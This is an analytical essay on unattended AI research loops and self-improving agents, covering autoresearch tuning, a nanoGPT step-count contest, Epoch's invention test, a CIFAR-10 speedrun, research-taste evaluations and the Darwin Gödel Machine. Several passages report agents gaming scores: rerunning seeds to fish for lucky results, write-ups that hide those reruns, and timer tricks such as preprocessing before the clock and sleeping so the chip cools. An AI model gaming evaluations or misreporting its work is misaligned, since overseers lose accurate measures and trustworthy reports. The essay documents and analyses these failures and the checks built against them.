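Other parts of the set-up put the agents at a disadvantage. They had no web search or other tools, while Karpathy's agent had internet access. The standard optimizers also got some human help, because Karpathy had already picked the settings worth exposing and the researchers had chosen sensible ranges for them.

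The agent limited to the 14 settings showed something like the timidity Karpathy described. It made tiny changes close to the starting point, so it almost never ran out of memory, but it gained very little. LLAMBO, by contrast, crashed about as often as random search, even though its language model could see every earlier crash.

The hybrid with Opus 4.6 had the best average. Its lead over TPE is 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, so the lead is probably real, but three runs are too few to be sure. Ferreira and colleagues also write that a 0.8-billion-parameter model is enough for the hybrid to beat every standard optimizer, but with that model its lead over TPE is again only 0.0002.

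In one of the hybrid's runs, the language model made 32 percent of the proposals and 25 percent of the improvements, so its trials succeeded slightly less often than CMA-ES's. Some of its changes reflected knowledge, such as rounding a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. When Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen 27B decide 80 percent of the trials, the score was 0.9902, hardly better than the starting score.

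Switching the code-editing agent from Qwen 27B to Opus 4.6 closed nearly all of its 0.0046 gap with TPE, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Qwen. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the near tie with TPE applies to agents from early 2026. Newer agents have had much longer runs on the related nanoGPT task, which the next section covers.

### Evidence that agents do more than tune

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) takes the opposite view. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days they completed 10,469 experiments on up to 16 H100s, using 3,227 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14,000 at $4.39 an hour. Li found that the choice of architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and the settings within an architecture only 6 percent. In a sample with the same number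 of experiments for each architecture, the choice of architecture explained 50 percent.

These percentages describe the task more than the agents. They show that architecture mattered, but it would matter just as much if a program chose designs at random. In Li's second test, on another set of collision videos, 31 randomly generated designs gave a share of 75 percent.

The agents also chose mostly from a list of six pretrained networks for turning video into numbers and five kinds of network for interpreting the resulting sequence. The decisive choice was V-JEPA 2, which other researchers had already trained on video and which all of the 100 best results used. The agents went beyond the list when they proposed combining the outputs of three pretrained networks, and the best of these designs ranked tenth.

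Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, against 0.965 for random designs. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after people had fixed the last of four serious bugs, when the agents could already draw on more than 7,000 earlier results, while random search had none. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project. That is lower than both scores in the comparison, so it cannot be on the same scale.

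People found bugs that the agents missed, which matters for whether the loop was unattended. The agents repaired most ordinary crashes on the first attempt, but they did not notice that the program was ignoring some of their instructions, such as which loss function to use, or that it was scoring thousands of experiments on the wrong data. The best score jumped after each of these errors was fixed.

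*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence. Its agents specialized in areas such as architecture, data or optimization, and shared a record of every result. They ran 1,197 trials across three tasks, and no person chose an experiment or repaired a failure during the search.

| Task | Measure | Start | End | Trials |
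|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, a language model that must fit in 16 MB | Bits per byte, lower is better | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 |
| 12-layer nanochat model | CORE, a benchmark score, higher is better | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | Seconds to reach 96 percent accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 |

Architecture specialists produced 13.1 percent of the trials. Ning and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the share that changed the program's structure, because other specialists sometimes rewrote it too. On the nanochat task, a specialist in computing systems noticed that the attention code used a slow method and switched all 12 layers to a faster one. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, raising the target from 12 tokens per parameter to 130, so much of the 38.7 percent gain in CORE reflects longer training.

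The agents could also learn from a near miss. In Parameter Golf, one change improved the score but made the model 2,056 bytes too large. Nine trials later, an agent had freed enough space to make the idea work. When Ning and colleagues took away the shared record, 200 trials produced 3 improvements instead of 16. The agents did more than adjust a fixed list of numbers, which answers the narrow form of the criticism. But Ning and colleagues say the agents combined known techniques and invented nothing comparable to the transformer.

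### Gains shrank as the searches went on

VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as aiming for research progress that continues "indefinitely" without human involvement. So far, long searches have slowed down. In Parameter Golf, the agents made 89 percent of their total gain in the first 200 of 900 trials. Li fits a curve in which the distance to the best possible score shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.11), where N is the number of experiments. On that curve, halving the remaining distance takes about 545 times as many experiments.

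Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after the first 300 trials. This is clear evidence of a plateau for the methods that crashed often and so fitted 500 or more trials into 24 hours. The code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 averaged only 302 trials, so the test cannot show whether it would have improved with more time.

Karpathy's own results loosely fit the same pattern. Ferreira and colleagues cite a run that reached a score of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. If the agent's later run reused the gains from that session, its 126 experiments improved the score by only about 0.008 more. The two rounds on the leaderboard cut training time by 11 percent and then 8 percent, but Karpathy changed the instructions between them.

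In one test, adding GPUs also sped up progress less than proportionally. A Hacker News commenter calculated that an agent with 16 GPUs reached the same result eight times as fast as an agent with one. If progress follows the growth law, λ is 0.75, since 16^0.75 is 8.

### Why the loop is not closed

As Kahn points out, the agent reads and edits the target model's code, not its own. VentureBeat is wrong to write that it "reads its own source code". The loop is therefore unattended but not closed, and S in the growth law stays constant. In the standard set-up, the target model has about 50 million parameters and trains for five minutes, while the research agent is usually a frontier model running on its vendor's computers.

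Results from Ferreira and colleagues' smallest agent suggest how far the target is from being able to do the agent's job. Qwen 0.8B has 16 times as many parameters as the target, and a large company had already trained it to write code, but the score stayed at 0.991 after it edited the training code for 24 hours. Qwen 27B did make progress, but it is 540 times the size of the target. If a single GPU had enough memory to train a model that large, training it on as much text as the target processes in five minutes would take about 45 hours, and the model would still have learned almost nothing. The loop would run about one experiment every two days instead of 100 a night.

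Improvements to the instructions in `program.md` could also feed back into the research. Karpathy suggests rewriting them over time to find the version that makes research go fastest, but in his design a person does the rewriting.

Karpathy expects the method to matter most at large companies. He wrote that "all LLM frontier labs will do this", with swarms of agents tuning small models and passing the most promising ideas up to larger ones. A person with one GPU can run the first stage, but testing the ideas on larger models takes more hardware at each step, and gains on small models may not generally carry over.

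## Two tests of whether unattended agents find new methods

The agents in the previous section mostly tuned settings or combined known techniques, but many of their searches were short or drew on other people's code. Two later tests gave stronger models more time and cut off their internet access. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect reported how 18 models did in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. In October, Epoch AI reported on a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published.

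### A contest to save training steps

Prime Intellect took its task from modded-nanoGPT (also called the nanoGPT speedrun), the contest where Karpathy's agent had looked for ideas. In the version it used, entrants train a 124-million-parameter model until its validation loss falls to 3.28, which means it gives the correct token an average probability of about 1 in 27. The score is the number of training steps needed. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the optimizer, the code that turns errors into corrections, adjusts the weights.

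Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 unattended runs, each on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The agents started from a well-tuned script that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, though the contest had not yet approved that entry. The agents knew a better method existed but had no copy of it.

Agents in earlier runs had abused the contest's statistics. Because the loss varies with the seed, an agent that repeats a recipe often enough will eventually get a loss below 3.28 by luck. Prime Intellect therefore required eight training runs for every record claim, with fixed seeds that the agent could not change. Averaging eight runs cuts the random variation by a factor of about 2.8. The average also had to be below 3.27859, which left roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. The agent could not edit the program that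 checked its claims, and the sandbox blocked all outside traffic except calls to the agent's own model. Another language model audited every run each hour, until Prime Intellect switched off this auditor after it had produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating.

The table covers seven of the models and shows the best run of each. The last two columns give the steps saved per day.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Saved per day, first day | Saved per day, afterwards |
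|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 170 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3,225 | 3,120 | 1.9 | 65 | 117 |

Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record. It led partly because its run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's, as Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. After 24 hours, the two models were 35 steps apart, which is less than the typical difference of about 54 steps between two runs of the same model. The 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is even weaker evidence of a difference. That near tie matters for the basement scenario because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model.

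Agents have made less progress in other tests. Prime Intellect mentions one by the company Intology, in which agents worked for 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and recovered less than 10 percent of five months of human progress. This share evidently depends a great deal on the models and on how the contest is set up.

### What the best run cost and how fast it slowed

The run used eight H200s for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours. Prime Intellect gives no price, but at the $4.39 an hour that Runpod charged for an H100, renting the GPUs would cost about $7,300. H200s usually rent for more, and the fees for using Fable 5 would add to the total. A small start-up or some individuals could afford this.

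Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and 284 in the next 7.7 days, so its daily rate fell to about an eighth of its first-day level. At the H100 price, computing cost about $3 per step saved on the first day and $23 afterwards. Nearly all the longer runs slowed in this way. The exception was Qwen3.8 Max, which had a poor first day.

The growth law gives a sense of how steep this is. The agent and its hardware stayed the same throughout, so research effort S was constant. In that case A^β rises in a straight line over time. If A is 1 at the start and counts how much fewer steps achieve, it had reached 3,290/3,010, or 1.093, after one day and 1.207 after 8.7 days. A straight line through these points requires

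1.207^β − 1 = 8.7 × (1.093^β − 1)

which gives a β of about 20. Since λ is at most 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, r would be no higher than about 0.05. Even if Fable 5 had used each gain to improve itself, a loop with this r would have slowed almost as sharply.

That figure comes from two points in one run, and it describes how quickly one small target runs out of improvements. It doesn't describe AI research as a whole, for which Cunningham and colleagues estimated an r near 1, because people who exhaust one target can move to another. The score also counts steps rather than time, so a change that slows every step can still improve it, and A here is only a rough measure of software efficiency. But an unattended loop usually has a single target, and this target was running out of improvements within a day.

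### Known ideas and careful experiments

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes included limits on the size of weights and updates, schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. All of them resembled published techniques.

People have gone further in the same contest. Muon, an optimizer that a contestant introduced in October 2024, cut training time by 21 percent on its own, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. Developers have since used Muon to train models as large as Kimi K2. Fable 5's whole run cut the number of steps by 17 percent, starting from a script that already used Muon.

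Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the models or from the contest, which rewards many small gains. Its agents had struggled to come up with ideas in earlier experiments too, perhaps because they focused on existing contest entries. Cutting off their internet access made them slightly more creative.

Most models found similar ideas, and the differences in score came largely from how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice lost row normalization, a useful technique, because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments with three seeds and ran eight only when the result looked promising. They also retried ideas that had failed, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new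 record by retuning a setting it had already explored. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

The estimate of random variation between training runs in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of these runs were near the top of the results. In 42, it also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPUs are not perfectly deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can remove most of the noise from a comparison by giving both recipes the same seed. It can then detect smaller improvements without using more compute.

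Several agents also built small simulations before using GPU time. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients in one of Muon's formulas and found some that were far cleaner than the standard set in its simulation. In real training, they made the loss 0.002 worse, so it rejected them. Kimi K3 was running in Prime Agent, a scaffold that lets a model keep its own working programs between experiments. But the paper *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records for the three models compared.

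### Epoch AI's test of invention

Prime Intellect's agents could do well by recombining what they knew, because their starting script lacked many known improvements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a harder task from Epoch AI, in which agents had to start from a strong existing post-training method and find a new one that did better. Epoch compared their gains with those of a method that people published in 2026, after the models' training data ended.

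That method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Developers often train a model to write code by having it attempt a problem and rewarding it if the program works. A failed 300-token program then gets a single low score, even if only one token was wrong, and the model has little indication of which one to change. But the computer usually also returns an error message. SDPO shows the model that message and has it predict its own attempt again, token by token. With the message in view, the model gives the mistaken token a lower probability, and SDPO trains the model to make similar predictions without the message. One failure thus provides hundreds of small corrections instead of one score, and no stronger teacher model is needed.

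Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, which would cost about $13,000 at the H100 price. The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access and had to do the whole project, from the first idea to the write-up.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from tricks outside the task. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, the figure fell to 15 percent. That remaining gain also seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. The longer report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts Fable 5 at 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

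The agents' write-ups gave a different impression. When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best result. The best of ten equally good runs will, by chance, score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, which makes the method look better than it is. Both agents recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the agents' mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. An unattended loop that accepted these reports would have built its next round on methods that did little.

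Owen and Bye also report on newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch then gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short of the published score. Having a good idea was not enough, because the models had trouble making it work. This matters a lot for a basement group, because most of the ideas it could use are already public.

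A comparison with one method is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and SDPO is hard to match. It is a successful project picked from a field where many fail, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not match it either. The test shows that these agents could not reliably produce a strong new method with about $13,000 of computing, but not that they are worse than a typical researcher.

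### Agents that exploit the score

Fable 5 produced both a real advance and a false one in a contest to train an image classifier. The goal was to reach 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, as fast as possible on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

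Fable 5's best program cut the time by 7.6 percent, to 1.828 seconds. It trained on shrunken images first and switched to full size later, so the early steps took less compute. People had long used this technique in contests with larger images, but no public entry in the CIFAR-10 contest had. Opus 4.8 had listed the same idea in one attempt but never tried it, on the mistaken assumption that the best entries already used it. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 improved on the record.

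The timing program had recorded a 22 percent gain for Fable 5, almost three times the real one. Most of the difference came from changes that lowered the measured time without making training more efficient. Fable 5 prepared the training images before the clock started. It also resubmitted the same code to try to get a faster machine, and had the program sleep for 60 seconds before timing began so that the chip could cool. People had to audit the code and rerun it 200 times to measure the real gain.

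The tricks often began after Fable 5 had finished the work it called "genuine". In one attempt, it reported that it was done when it still had half of its tokens left. The scaffold then prompted it to keep improving, and it turned to the cooling trick. Unattended loops include this kind of instruction by design. Karpathy's `program.md` has a rule against pausing, and Prime Intellect's prompt includes an instruction never to stop. Prime Intellect found no cheating in its own contest, but people had worked to close the loopholes that earlier agents had used. A loop on a new task would need similar work, and an agent under pressure to improve a score would probably find any loopholes the designers missed.

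Exploits also make it hard to measure a model's capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted its attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

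### Which expertise is scarce

Agents can now cheaply supply some of the scarce expertise that opponents of the basement scenario say AI research needs. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 knew the relevant techniques, wrote working code and handled noisy results better than many students would. Research also takes judgement about which question to ask, what evidence would settle it and when to give up on an approach. This judgement is harder to test because no program can score it.

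Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent based on Opus 4.8 two research questions from papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for GPUs, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper on it, and scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

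The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early ideas closely resembled those of the original researchers. They then rejected those ideas based on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Other AI models reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

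Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the AI reviews had already raised many of the same problems, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the failures recurred.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found a much better result for AI. It tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them once someone else has set the problem, which is one part of research judgement. In each of eight tasks, the model under test described an experiment, and a separate coding agent, always based on Opus 4.8, ran it. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. Each attempt could use one H100 for 40 hours,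 which cost about $176.

The main measure is how much less GPU time a model needs than the best expert to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The model probably chooses experiments better than these experts did, but how much better is uncertain.

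These results are compatible because the tests required different things. In TasteVal, people had chosen the problem and the score, and the tasks gave quick feedback, so a bad choice wasted only a few GPU-hours before its effect was visible. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Epoch's agents were given a score, but they had to beat a strong baseline by as much as a successful research project had. TasteVal's agents were compared with the best of two or more attempts by experts who had at most five days. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that failed the other two tests.

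METR had noticed a similar pattern in earlier work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents often beat people at simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. For the main nanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed. Fable 5's run looks cheaper, at roughly $430 of computing per 1 percent of steps saved. But that figure leaves out the model's fees, and Fable 5 started from a script with known improvements still to make.

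Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents could do the engineering, which also seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that models struggled to carry out a published method. But writing a program that runs is easier than getting a new training method to work well. When the first results are poor, a researcher has to decide whether the idea, the settings or a bug caused them, and Fable 5.1 gave up at about that point.

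Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it is harder still, because there are no results to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the views of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, versus an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. Researchers' preferences are an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded.

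Agents may also fail to use the expertise they have. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like settings and running time but not how the model learned. These averaged 0.126 on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 122 submissions that did change how the model learned averaged 0.226. When the agents used more reasoning, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8 to 64 percent. More reasoning may also have improved the submissions in other ways, so the difference in scores cannot be attributed entirely to this change.

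A basement group can now buy or download a model that does part of an expert's work. A multiplier of 2.3 lets a single H100 reach some results in less than half the time, which helps a group that cannot afford more chips. But its rivals can use the same model, and a large lab gets the same multiplier on far more hardware. The group must still choose a worthwhile problem and build a score that the agent cannot cheat, and the tests so far give little reason to leave those jobs to the agent.

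This could change quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When they put the new trend into a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the estimated probability that better research taste alone could set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive, since it assumes the trend continues and that eight quick tasks represent frontier research.

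The final scores in TasteVal also improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because extra GPU time brings diminishing returns within each task. Suppose every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to the score. A model that is 0.1 ahead of an expert then has a multiplier of 2, and one that is 0.2 ahead has a multiplier of 4. The multiplier can therefore rise fast while final scores improve only modestly, and a foom would need large gains in results.

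## Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in Karpathy's autoresearch and the contests that followed it improved small target models, which did not make the agents themselves more capable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent edits its own scaffold, and the edited agent then makes the next edit. Lenat's EURISKO similarly modified its own heuristics, but Lenat had to prune the bad ones. The DGM runs without human intervention between rounds, and is the closest a small group has come to running a closed loop.

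*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the DGM, a system built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical AI systems, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead.

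### How the loop works

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The program draws a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
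3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Working children join the archive, even if they score lower than their parents. The program discards the rest.

The draw favors agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

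w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

With no children, an agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047, so the weaker agent is about a tenth as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two agents' chances are nearly equal.

The archive keeps changes that only help later. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

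### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, where it must write shorter programs in several languages. They also ran versions of the DGM that each lacked one part of the design.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
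| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly in fees for commercial models. A small group could afford that. The scores date from 2025 and the main model from October 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The differences between the versions are still informative.

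When the first agent makes all the edits, the loop is unattended but not closed, because the edited agents never make edits themselves. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the improvement did not depend on closing the loop. The other 11 points did depend on it, as did 10 of the 24 points gained on Polyglot. The edited agents also seem to have become better editors, since 51 percent of the children in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 33 percent when the first agent made all the edits.

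These SWE-bench figures come from one run of each version, so some of the difference could be luck. But three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which makes a 10-point gap hard to explain by chance.

The headline scores overstate the gain. The search picked its best Polyglot agent using the same tasks that produced its 38 percent score. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain about a third smaller than the headline one.

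The better agents also tended to use more computation. One edit made the agent try again, up to a total of three attempts, if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Another made it produce several solutions and ask a model to choose one. Software efficiency, A in the growth law, therefore rose less than the scores did.

Other useful edits let the agent view selected lines of a file, or replace a piece of text without rewriting the text around it. Programmers had already given other coding agents such tools. OpenHands, a human-designed, open-source agent built around the same version of Claude, solved 51.0 percent of the 200 SWE-bench tasks. Bringing the DGM's bare scaffold to roughly the level of this publicly available one cost $22,000.

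It is unclear whether the gains were levelling off. Progress soon slowed when the first agent made all the edits, but the full DGM was still improving late in the run, since its best agent descended from one made in round 56. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, and a single run of 80 rounds is too short for a useful estimate of r.

### The limit set by frozen weights

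The DGM can rewrite its scaffold, but Claude's weights, o1's diagnosis step, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents all stay the same. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents better coding scores as a sign that the system has also become better at improving itself. That is partly true, because editing a scaffold is a coding task, but improving the model inside the scaffold requires training it, which the DGM never does.

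Fixed weights can limit how much a scaffold improves a model's score. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark on each attempt, and no chance on the other half. With one attempt per task, it scores 20 percent. If the scaffold allows more attempts and always recognizes a correct answer, the expected score rises to 32 percent with two attempts, 44 percent with four and 49 percent with eight, but it can't exceed 50 percent. In practice the limit is less strict, since better tools can let the model solve some tasks it otherwise couldn't.

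Measured gains from giving a fixed model more computation are also modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a comparison of 34 ways to do this, such as having several copies of a model debate or vote. The best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times as much computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open research question how far such methods can improve a fixed model.

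In the DGM's own results on Polyglot, switching models improved the score slightly more than the full run of 80 rounds of edits did. With OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks, the edits raised the agent's score to 30.7 percent. When Zhang and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unedited first agent, it scored 32.0 percent.

The edits did carry over to other models and tasks, though unevenly:

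| Where the edits came from | Where Zhang and colleagues tested them | First agent | Edited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
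| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains of about one point in the last two rows could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalize. The first row is much stronger evidence. It also shows that the newer Claude raised the edited agent from 50.0 to 59.5 percent without another round of edits, so the loop did not produce that gain.

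An agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as future work, and say they left it out because training is complex and needs a lot of computation. Opponents of the basement scenario expect a small group to run short of resources at this same step.

### Editing the editing procedure

A useful test, proposed in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), is whether a change the system keeps alters how it makes the next improvement. The DGM passes only in part, because its agents get better at carrying out edits, but o1 still chooses those edits by following a fixed prompt.

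Later systems changed other parts of the design. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, a 2025 successor, chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants does, because the agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants. Live-SWE-Agent has no separate period of evolution. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it edits its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

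*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went furthest toward an agent that can also improve how it improves itself. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that carries out tasks and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a single instruction, to modify any part of the code, and can replace that instruction too.

The new design did not speed up progress on coding. Across five runs of 80 rounds, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about the same gain as the DGM's. The design helped more on other tasks, where doing the work well doesn't make an agent better at editing code. Hyperagents scored 71 percent on test papers when predicting whether conferences would accept them, while the original DGM typically stayed at zero. A DGM that people had adapted to the task scored 59 percent,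 which was not significantly worse than the hyperagents' score.

The main experiment tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. In runs on paper review and on designing rewards for training robots, the meta agents had built themselves tools for tracking scores and remembering lessons. One meta agent noted that version 55 rejected too many papers and version 64 was better balanced. The researchers then moved these meta agents to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems and stopped them from changing further.

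After 50 rounds, the best agents they produced graded 63 percent of solutions correctly, while the original meta agents typically produced agents that scored zero. Moving only the meta agent gave 62 percent, and moving only the task agent gave 10 percent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. But the zero scores came from answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain probably reflects ability the model already had.

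The evidence that such gains compound is much weaker. When the moved hyperagents could keep editing themselves, they reached 64 percent after 200 rounds, only one percentage point more than the frozen meta agents had reached in 50. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier learning gave the moved hyperagents a faster start, but most of their advantage was gone by the end. In another run, the system began with a good human-designed grader, and 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

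One would expect gains to shrink near a ceiling when the model and the set of tasks are fixed. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a research roadmap from November 2026, still treats it as an open question whether better improvement mechanisms can compound across generations.

### ShinkaEvolve and the cost of a sample

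If a loop cannot get more computing power, it can try to learn more from each experiment. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system designed for this. Language models propose changes to a program, and the system tests the results and builds on the good ones. It saves experiments in three ways:

- It balances refining the best programs with exploring less promising ones.
- It rejects proposals that are too similar to programs it already has, before spending anything on testing them.
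- It keeps track of which language models make useful proposals and calls on those more often.

ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is in circle packing, a geometry problem about fitting circles into a limited space. It beat the solution found by AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind. Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, says it used 150 samples (proposed programs), while earlier methods needed thousands.

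ShinkaEvolve runs unattended, but it improves only the program it is working on, not its own search method or language models.

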